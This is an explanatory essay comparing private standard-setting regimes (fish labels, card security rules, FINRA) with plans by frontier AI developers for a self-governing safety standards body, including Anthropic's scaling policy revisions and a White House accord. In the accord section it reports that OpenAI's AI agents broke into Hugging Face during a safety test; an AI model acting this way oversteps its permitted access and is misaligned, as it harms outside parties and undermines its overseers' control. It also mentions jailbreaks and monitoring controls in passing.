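# What Private Standard-Setting Bodies in Other Industries Reveal About AI Self-Governance

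## What is a private standard-setting body?

In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, were planning a private body to write safety standards for their own industry. Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had not yet set out what powers it would have to enforce its rules.

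A private standard-setting body is an organisation outside government that writes rules for an industry. Such bodies are common, and the idea is old. Medieval guilds set quality rules for their members' goods. Usually someone checks which firms or products meet the rules, and a firm that fails loses something it wants, such as a label, a customer or access to a payment network. This checking is called conformity assessment. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what other industries' standards could teach AI, uses a definition from two international standards bodies, a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", whether by testing, inspection, auditing, certification or accreditation. That definition covers jobs that different organisations often do, and following one product through the process makes them easier to tell apart.

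### A tin of mackerel

Some tins of fish in British supermarkets carry a small blue label owned by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit organisation. The standard behind the label, which the MSC wrote, covers the state of the fish stock, the effect of fishing on the ecosystem and how the fishery is run. Setting standards is nearly all the MSC does. Applying is voluntary, and the MSC does not inspect fisheries itself. It also says it takes no money for assessments.

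An organisation called a certifier checks a firm or product against the standard and issues the certificate. MSC's *How we meet best practice* describes how this works for a fishery. The certifier sends a team to visit the fishery, interview staff and collect evidence from outsiders, including people who object. The team scores the fishery, two independent scientists review the draft scores, and a second qualified person at the certifier makes the final decision. Every company that later buys and sells the fish as certified needs its own audit, so that a labelled tin can be traced to a certified source.

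But a certifier might be careless, or too friendly with the fisheries it assesses, so an accreditor checks and licenses the certifiers. For the MSC, the accreditor is Assurance Services International (ASI), which also accredits certifiers of forest products. FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM Trada* records that ASI found one of these certifiers, BM Trada, missing violations at a company it certified, and then judged that BM Trada had not done enough to correct the problem. From 10 February 2020, BM Trada could take on no new certification clients, though it had to keep auditing its existing ones. ASI lifted the suspension in September. ASI can also withdraw a certifier's accreditation altogether. In the palm oil scheme, according to RSPO, the body that runs it, a certifier that loses its accreditation can issue no more certificates, and its existing ones stay valid for only 90 days while their holders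 look for another certifier.

The Aquaculture Stewardship Council (ASC), which runs a similar label for farmed fish, names the same three parties in its system: the scheme's owner, the accreditor and the certifier. None of them buys fish, which matters a good deal for enforcement, the remaining job.

Certifiers can suspend a certificate, as they did for north-east Atlantic mackerel. In September 2018, the scientific council that advises governments on the stock warned that it had fallen below 2.75 million tonnes, the level at which managers are supposed to act. According to MSC's announcement, the certifiers ran an expedited audit that November and then suspended the certificates of every fishery working the stock. Mackerel caught on or after 2 March 2019 could not carry the label. The suspension affected fisheries in eight countries, and The Press and Journal's *Scottish mackerel has been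 stripped of an important certification label* described the certificate as a key factor in what supermarkets choose to sell.

Supermarkets went on selling the mackerel for seven years after its MSC certification was suspended. *Major UK supermarkets pull back from northeast Atlantic mackerel over overfishing fears* (2026) reports that Waitrose became the first British retailer to suspend buying it, in February 2026, and that M&S followed within days. They seem to have been responding to new scientific advice to cut catches by 70%, after which the coastal states had made a cut of only 48%. The MSC label still had some influence on what retailers did next, as Morrisons said it would fill all its mackerel tins with a Chilean species from an MSC-certified fishery. In *Mackerel sustainabilty*, a letter to Waitrose, the Scottish government minister Gougeon (2026) called the retailer's decision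 extremely disappointing, but Waitrose was free to make it.

A shop in this position is a gatekeeper, a party that can shut a non-compliant firm out of something it needs. The MSC can set standards for fish stocks and certifiers can suspend certificates, but the loss to a fishing company depends on what buyers do. In the mackerel case, the fishing companies could not have fixed the problem alone. Governments set the quotas, and MSC's *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need* concedes that fishers' own efforts cannot earn a certificate while governments fail to agree on quotas. The seven-year delay therefore shows how little a certificate may matter to buyers, but it is a poor test of whether firms respond to a penalty they can avoid.

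The payment card industry has the same division of labour, with a much stronger gatekeeper. Card companies including Mastercard and American Express created the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006, and it writes the security rules for businesses that handle card data. The council's *What are the consequences to my business if I do not comply* (2012) says that it "does not impose any consequences for non-compliance", though individual card companies may. The rules are binding only because of contracts. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) explains that a merchant that wants to take cards needs an arrangement with a bank, which has a contract with the card companies.

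### Who runs the body, and what stands behind it

Some private bodies belong to the firms they regulate. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chemical manufacturers wrote their own safety and environmental code through their trade association. The planned AI body would reportedly be of this type. Firms know their trade better than outsiders do, and they have a reason to care about each other's conduct when one firm's accident damages public trust in all of them. But they also have a reason to write rules they already meet.

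Other bodies answer to parties that deal with the regulated firms and stand to lose money when those firms fail, usually customers or insurers. Fire insurers, for example, paid for the early work of the laboratory now called UL, whose mark appears on American electrical goods. Card companies are in much the same position towards merchants. Such a body has less reason to be lenient with a firm, but it tends to focus on losses that reach its owners and much less on harm to anyone else.

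Mixed bodies give the industry's critics a vote. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers, so timber companies cannot pass a rule without the consent of people who may have spent years campaigning against them. This makes bargaining slow, and there is a real chance that companies will leave and start a scheme with easier rules.

Who runs a body is a separate matter from how much force its rules have. The fish label is almost purely voluntary. The card rules are formally voluntary, but a shop that cannot take cards may not survive. Sometimes the law itself requires a private certificate. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires approval by a recognised private laboratory for 39 types of product used at work, the most familiar being electrical equipment. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains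 that private organisations write the test standards and private laboratories certify the products, while the agency recognises and audits the laboratories. OSHA can penalise employers who use uncertified equipment. It has no authority over manufacturers, but they seek certification anyway because so many of their customers are employers.

FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms, is at the legally binding end. Its rules and penalties bind the industry by law, and a public agency oversees it. According to Stan, the three AI companies took FINRA as their model. But without a government behind it, a body like FINRA would be much closer to the fish label, unless some gatekeeper stepped in.

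### When does a firm obey?

The simplest account treats obedience as a calculation. A firm follows a rule when

*p* × *F* + *R* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects a violation, *F* is the penalty if they do, *R* is any reward the firm gets from membership and would give up by breaking the rule, and *G* is what it gains by breaking it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a canner could save £400,000 a year by putting cheaper, uncertified fish in its labelled tins. Auditors have a 20% chance of catching it, the penalty is £1 million, and the label lets it charge prices that bring in an extra £150,000 a year. The expected penalty is £200,000. Adding the £150,000 from the label gives £350,000, which is less than the £400,000 saved, so the canner cheats. If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the total becomes £450,000, and the canner is better off being honest.

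That calculation overstates the deterrent, because a canner that cheats in secret keeps its label, and the higher prices, until someone catches it. It loses the reward only with probability *p*, so the reward belongs inside the penalty and the condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*. At 30% detection the left side is £345,000, which is too low to deter cheating. Deterrence would take a detection rate of about 35%, compared with 25% in the simpler version. *R* counts in full only when it comes from actually obeying the standard, as when a safer factory has fewer fires.

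The four jobs affect different parts of the inequality. Certifiers determine *p*, and accreditors keep them from letting it fall. *F* depends mostly on the gatekeeper. The standard setter mainly affects *G*. A stricter rule usually costs more to follow, which increases the gain from breaking it, so a body that tightens its standard and changes nothing else should expect more cheating.

Members of a voluntary body can also leave to avoid a penalty. If a canner gains only £150,000 a year from membership, it would need to look almost seven years ahead before paying a £1 million fine made more sense than resigning. The penalty in a voluntary scheme can therefore never be much larger than the value of belonging. Gatekeepers and laws probably matter so much mainly because they increase what a member loses by leaving.

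This simplifies how real firms behave. Managers rarely know *p*, some would follow a sensible rule without any threat, and many violations come from neglect rather than a decision. The inequality is still useful for finding the weak point in a scheme, because a term close to zero is usually easy to spot.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

The MSC reports that around 30% of seafood worldwide is mislabelled, while DNA tests put the rate for fish with the MSC label below 1%. The MSC takes the low rate as proof that its checks work, and it may be right. But a company that volunteers for audits of its supply chain probably kept decent records already, and a company that swaps species on purpose has good reason not to volunteer. The two figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the audits and how much from the kind of company that signs up.

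This problem, called self-selection, affects almost every claim about private regimes. It can also work in reverse. Firms with bad records may have the most use for a respectable label, and if enough of them join, a scheme that does some good will look useless or even harmful.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate a private body's effect on its members. They can compare members with non-members of similar size, location, products and past record, which helps as long as the comparison doesn't miss an important difference. Or they can compare members with their own past, but industries tend to create private bodies just after a disaster, when they are also under outside pressure to improve. The nuclear operators founded their institute in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. Researchers who only compared safety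 before and after would attribute all of the improvement to the institute. A better method is to combine the two comparisons and test whether members improved more than similar non-members over the same period. The most powerful regimes leave hardly any non-members to compare, so the evidence on their effects tends to be the most limited.

Low counts of violations can also mislead, because a scheme that finds few may have either honest members or poor auditors. BM Trada's client looked compliant until ASI checked BM Trada's work.

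Seven industries have private regimes with records long enough to compare with AI: payment cards, electrical products, forests, chemicals, nuclear power, web certificates (which let a browser confirm that a site is what it claims to be) and securities. In each, a private body does at least one of the four jobs, and outsiders have documented both failures and successes. Narayanan and colleagues drew their lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. Their set includes public regulators such as OSHA, so it is less useful for judging what firms can manage among themselves. All seven regimes compared here lasted, and schemes that collapsed early leave few records, so the group probably makes private regulation look somewhat better than it is.

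Private standard-setting bodies differ widely in how much outside power backs them. A forest label depends largely on buyers who care about it, and the chemical makers' code began with little backing beyond their own association. Browser makers can make a company's certificates worthless by refusing to trust them. Nuclear operators answer to a federal regulator whatever their institute decides, and a brokerage firm that defies FINRA can lose the right to do business. A good record at FINRA is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary body of AI companies would do as well.

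## What have frontier AI developers agreed to so far?

The three companies planning SAFA, their proposed standards authority, have been making safety promises since 2023, as have some other frontier AI developers (companies that train models at or near the limit of what AI can do). Some of these promises are policies that individual companies wrote for themselves. Others are agreements among several companies, or between companies and the White House. State laws have begun to require parts of them, but most are still voluntary.

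### Policies that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published the best-documented of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model passed a set threshold, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, described levels two and three in detail, and left the later ones largely blank, to fill in once it knew more about the risks.

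In a sentence of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment covered releasing models as well as developing them.

Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the idea, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks.

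Anthropic wrote the rules in its policy and did most of the checking itself. It published the results of its first yearly review in October 2024 and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, which seems fair for the three-day delay. Its remedy for the missed deadline was to extend it to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse, which may well be true. But Anthropic could make that change because it wrote the rules, whereas a fishery that fails its audit cannot change the standard it was audited against.

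In May 2025, the month it first put its level-three safeguards into use, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons for the rewrite at some length but did not mention the pause.

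One reason was that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too crude to show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Any standard setter in AI faces this problem, because a rule that applies above a threshold relies on a test for crossing it, and when the test is unclear, a lot depends on who interprets the result.

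Anthropic's other reasons were that the federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

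The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a published roadmap. It calls the roadmap's goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on them. By 2 April it had met two. One was to launch ambitious research projects on information security, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

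Outside checks became somewhat stronger at the same time. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it, although none of its models required this in February. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to approve that choice and to request a review itself. In the previous section's inequality, the chance of detection probably went up. But there are also fewer possible breaches to detect, because a company cannot breach a nonbinding goal.

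In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change but was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks that making such specific commitments was the mistake and that aspirational goals work better.

A promise to pause is useful only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and intense competition is the most likely reason, though one can reasonably argue that a lone pause would achieve little if rivals carried on. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but a company with no policy has the same freedom.

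### The Frontier Model Forum

Rivals may not follow a policy that one company sets for itself, and an obvious remedy is a joint agreement. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023.

The Frontier Model Forum can be selective about whom it admits. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. These admission conditions ask for little that a large developer would not do anyway.

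The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers: flaws in models (including "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), threats, and worrying new capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* makes clear that sharing is voluntary. A member that keeps a discovery to itself has therefore probably not broken the agreement, and the other members may never find out.

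This matters less than it might seem, because exchanging warnings needs little enforcement. Developers face many of the same attackers, and a company that passes on a warning can hope to receive one later. Getting a member to delay a profitable model would need more enforcement. A developer can train models, sell them and raise money without belonging to the Forum, so the threat of losing membership could hardly outweigh the profit from a major release.

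### The White House accord

The broadest agreement so far is a set of safety commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump at the White House. It followed an accident during a safety test earlier that year, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source AI software.

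Frontier AI developers have signed what the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These appear to be the same agreement, since the date, the signatories and the number of commitments (four) all match. Duball lists xAI where the White House lists SpaceX, but xAI is part of SpaceX. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not indicate the agreement's scope.

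Under the accord, each company designs and adopts its own internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It gives the staff in charge enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders assess the company, and an independent committee of its board reviews progress.

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' self-policing. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint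 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) is sympathetic to the agreement but describes it as a voluntary document that leaves questions open.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
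- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

The pledges remain voluntary, and the last one, on board review, is worded more weakly than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold the review.

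Public deadlines make the first steps easy to check. In January anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will look bad next to five that have. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the December statement doesn't commit the companies to publishing the auditors' findings. The "minimum internal standards" may also differ from company to company, in which case an auditor could give a clean report to a firm that had set itself an easy standard. The MSC's system avoids this problem because every certifier works from the same text.

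### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had given outsiders access before the December meeting, on terms each company negotiated for itself. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR's staff report, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

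OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These terms give outsiders a much better view than testing a finished product would, and Anthropic made a real concession by forgoing a veto. The limits matter most when the findings are bad. A company that can remove confidential details could, even in good faith, remove the ones that make a criticism convincing, because the most damaging evidence about a model is often also commercially sensitive. Delay is a subtler problem. A warning about a model is most useful before customers depend on it, and developers replace models so quickly that a report held back for a few months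 may describe one that hardly anyone still uses.

It is unclear whether such reviewers would count as the external auditor that the White House accord calls for. Nobody has yet settled what qualifies a person to audit a frontier AI developer, which is one of the questions SAFA is supposed to decide.

### The plan for SAFA

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 he proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, as an alternative to a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The body would test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could afford top technical staff and the computing power for large-scale tests, according to remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI,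 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have privately discussed an AI safety standards body. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together.

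They had first wanted the government to take part, and the White House drafted an executive order. The most detailed account in the public press, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, retells The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site. It says the government plan collapsed because of public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips many developers use. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

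So they went ahead alone. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed the plan. 李 lists four functions for it:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

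The third of these would probably change the most. At present Anthropic can double the interval between its own tests or narrow its own security standard with a footnote. If SAFA wrote the detailed rules, a company that wanted an easier rule would have to persuade its rivals or leave. The fourth would make SAFA an accreditor as well as a standard setter. The MSC avoids combining these roles by having a separate organisation license certifiers.

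The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they wanted to supplement the government's tests. The division of work between the two bodies was still undecided.

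Membership was unsettled too. The group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-source models in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could cover their models later if the models passed a capability threshold, which SAFA would set. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel in the name of safety. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a separate antitrust suit that accuses four developers of agreeing to slow down.

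The companies had begun looking for people to run it. The names under discussion included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI research non-profit METR, was a possible scientific adviser. According to 金融界, the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but others on the list had not heard from them.

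Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord five days after the plan became public. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a government-backed body that would write common rules, but the accord lets each company write its own. The simpler explanation for the signing is that the accord committed their companies to much less, though the Hugging Face incident may have changed their minds about safety commitments in general.

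The September reports did not specify SAFA's penalties or name a gatekeeper that would act on its findings. A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted SAFA would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution. As of early December, there was no public report that SAFA had launched.

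## How do card networks make merchants follow a security standard?

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard were gatekeepers before they had a common security standard to enforce, because any shop that wanted to take cards already had to accept their terms. By early December 2026, no one had named a gatekeeper for SAFA.

According to Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), each network at first ran its own security programme, so a shop that took several brands of card could face several sets of rules. Visa published the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, building on its own programmes, and the other networks aligned theirs with it. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard. The council's announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands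 Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), promised one set of technical rules and audit procedures, but each network kept its own programme for making merchants comply.

PCI DSS has twelve main requirements. The version in force until March 2024 split them into 252 detailed ones, with 417 procedures for testing them. Most are ordinary computer security, spelled out. Among other things, a merchant must:

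- change the default passwords that come with new equipment
- delete a card's security code once the bank has approved the payment
- install critical security patches within a month
- scan its network for weaknesses every quarter
- keep a year's records of who used its systems, with the last three months ready to hand

Checking whether a shop ran a scan last quarter is much easier than checking whether an AI model has crossed a threshold for dangerous knowledge. But Verizon concedes that assessors still rely largely on their own opinion to judge whether a merchant meets a requirement and can keep meeting it.

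### From the network to the till

The council leaves fines to the card networks, but the networks mostly have no contract with merchants. They reach merchants through the acquiring bank, which handles a merchant's card payments.

A network's contract with the bank makes the bank responsible for its merchants' security. The bank's contract with the merchant then requires the merchant to follow PCI DSS and to repay the bank for anything the network charges on the merchant's account. If a network decides that a merchant broke the rules, the money moves in three steps:

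1. The network charges the bank.
2. The bank pays the network.
3. The bank recovers the money from the merchant, often by taking it out of the merchant's account.

None of these steps requires going to court. A merchant that disagrees has to sue to get its money back, which is a much weaker position than refusing to pay.

Card networks can raise a merchant's processing fees, fine it every month until it fixes a problem, and fine it again after a breach, according to O'Reilly's *Compliance and Compliance Programmes*. The networks don't publish how much they charge, but *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* gives industry estimates of $5,000 to $100,000 a month. The top figure comes to $1.2 million a year, which is a minor expense for a large retailer but would put a restaurant out of business.

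Banks and networks could also stop a merchant from taking cards, but doing so would cost them money. The bank earns fees from the merchant and might lose its business to a less strict competitor, and the network earns money on every payment. *Weak Enforcement* concludes that a merchant can break the standard with its bank's knowledge and keep taking cards for a small monthly penalty.

### Who has to prove what

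The networks sort merchants into levels, mainly by the number of card payments they take. Visa's top level starts at 6 million transactions a year, according to the website PCI Compliance Cost (2026), and Visa can move a merchant of any size into it after a breach. American Express has its own levels.

A top-level merchant generally needs a full report on its compliance every year, usually from a Qualified Security Assessor, an outside auditor the council has approved. Smaller merchants usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, which comes in several versions depending on how the merchant handles cards. An online shop that sends customers to another company's payment page has a short form, while a shop that stores card numbers has a very long one. Many merchants also need a quarterly scan by an Approved Scanning Vendor, a firm that probes their internet-facing systems for known weaknesses.

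The council sets the standard and also trains and approves the assessors and scanning firms. SAFA's founders have discussed the same combination of roles. The merchant pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest.

Millions of small shops probably have to assess themselves, since a full audit could cost more than the fraud it prevented. But self-assessment is very unlikely to detect violations. A café owner who ticks "yes" beside a question about firewalls without understanding it will probably never hear about it again unless thieves break into the system. For most small merchants, then, the chance of a penalty depends much more on whether they suffer a breach than on any audit.

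### Genesco's $13 million

Visa imposed the best-documented penalty over a breach at Genesco, an American retailer that owned the shoe chain Journeys and the hat chain Lids. In December 2010 Genesco announced that hackers had broken into its network. Genesco had found software that copies data as it passes through the network, but Digital Transactions reports that the company never found forensic evidence that anyone had stolen card data.

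In June 2011 Visa fined Genesco's two banks $5,000 each for non-compliance. Much larger charges followed in January 2013, and the banks passed them on to Genesco. According to eWeek, Wells Fargo took $12 million from Genesco's account and Fifth Third Bank took $1.3 million. Out-Law News (2013) puts the disputed total at $13,298,900.16. Mastercard also fined Genesco, though Retail Dive says the sum was substantially smaller.

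Less than 0.1% of Visa's total was a fine for breaking the standard. Nearly all the rest was meant to cover fraud on the cards and related costs. The system therefore charges merchants mainly for the damage from a breach. A merchant that ignores PCI DSS and has no breach may pay a few thousand dollars, while one that suffers a breach can owe millions.

Genesco sued Visa in a federal court in Tennessee in March 2013, saying it had followed the standard all along. According to Finextra's *Retailer sues Visa over data breach penalties*, Genesco argued that PCI DSS let merchants send card data unencrypted while they waited for approval of a magnetic-stripe payment, and that the hackers had exploited this. If that is right, a merchant could follow every rule and still have its customers' data stolen.

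Genesco also argued that Visa had broken its contracts with the banks by ignoring its own conditions for such charges. Those conditions included that a violation had made the theft possible and that thieves had taken details from at least 10,000 accounts.

Genesco argued in its suit that the charges were "legally unenforceable penalties", as quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Owner of Lids Journeys Sues Visa over PCI Fines* (2013). American courts generally won't enforce a contract term that sets a payment far above any reasonable estimate of the loss. The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach* reports Genesco's claim that the non-compliance fines did not represent actual damages. This argument had the widest implications because a ruling for Genesco on it could have undermined fines against every other merchant.

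The parties settled before the courts answered the question. In the year to January 2017, Genesco reported an $8.9 million gain from a litigation settlement over its "network intrusion expenses". The announcement doesn't name Visa, but RSI Security's *Who Enforces PCI Compliance* links about $9 million to the Visa case. Genesco's *10-Q*, a quarterly filing, suggests the settlement came between May and July 2016. If so, Genesco recovered about two-thirds of the money more than three years after losing it, and Visa kept its rules.

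### A restaurant in Utah

Genesco had billions of dollars in annual sales and could afford a long lawsuit. Stephen and Cissy McComb owned Cisero's, an Italian restaurant and nightclub in Park City, Utah. In March 2008 Elavon, which processed their card payments, told them that their computers had been breached. According to KSL, a local broadcaster, two reviews by specialists the processor had approved found no evidence of a breach. Visa fined them $5,000 anyway, and then Visa and Mastercard added fines totalling $60,000. Finextra's *PCI security standards in the dock* gives a higher figure of $90,000.

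U.S. Bank, Elavon's parent, took all the money in the restaurant's account, about $10,000. Elavon then sued for more, and the McCombs countersued.

The trouble may have started with the till software, which the restaurant had bought from Micros. WeLiveSecurity's *Merchants push back on credit card breach fines* (2012) describes an allegation that the software stored card data unencrypted, in violation of the standard. The McCombs said they did not know this, and it's hard to see how most restaurant owners would have known.

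In their counterclaim, summarised in The Green Sheet, the McCombs said that they could not negotiate the contract, that merchants had no access to Visa's rules, and that PCI DSS did not yet apply when they signed. They also said Elavon had accepted the fines and passed them on without giving the McCombs a chance to defend themselves. Schneier's *PCI Lawsuit* quotes a report that called this the first known case to challenge the heart of the system.

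These are one side's claims, but the last is plausible given how the contracts work. The network charges the bank, so the merchant is not a party to the decision, and the bank has less reason to fight a charge it can pass on. Banks do sometimes object. Both of Genesco's banks appealed their $5,000 fines, but according to Genesco's suit, Visa had still not replied almost two years later.

### When a state adopts the standard

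Three American states wrote parts of this private system into law. Minnesota was the first, in 2007. It banned merchants from keeping security codes, PINs and the full contents of the magnetic stripe after a payment, and it made merchants that kept this data repay banks' costs after a breach.

Nevada went further and, since 2010, has required businesses that take cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. The council can therefore change what Nevada law requires by publishing a new version, without a vote in the state legislature. Nevada also protects compliant businesses from liability for damages after a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

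A 2010 Washington State law uses the standard only to limit businesses' liability. A large business that carelessly exposes card data may have to pay banks for replacing the cards, unless it passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year. This gives businesses more reason to get certified than to stay secure for the rest of the year.

### Moving the loss instead of writing a rule

In October 2015 the networks used a different method against counterfeit cards in the United States. Thieves could copy the data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card and use it in shops. A chip produces a new code for every payment, so a copy is of little use in a shop with a chip reader. Many other countries already used chips. To switch, American banks would have to issue new cards and shops would have to buy new terminals, and neither gained much by switching first.

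Before October 2015, the bank that had issued the genuine card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. After that, the loss fell on whichever side had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only the stripe, the shop's side paid. If both sides had chips, or neither did, the issuing bank still paid.

Merchants didn't have to buy chip terminals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terminal costs $500 and lasts five years. An electronics shop that loses $2,000 a year to counterfeit fraud should buy one right away, while a bakery that loses $20 a year could reasonably wait. A rule requiring chip terminals would have made both buy one. The new arrangement also didn't need assessors, since the record of each payment shows whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal read it. In the inequality for when a firm obeys, the chance of detection was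 close to 100% and the penalty equaled the fraud loss.

American shops adopted chip cards quickly. By Visa's count, the number accepting them rose from about 400,000 in September 2015 to more than 3 million by the end of 2018, and counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded fell by roughly three-quarters. The drop in fraud overall was smaller, because thieves could move to shops that had not upgraded, or to the internet, where chips don't help. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so chips caused only part of that rise. Petrol stations, which faced expensive work on their pumps, had until April 2021 to upgrade.

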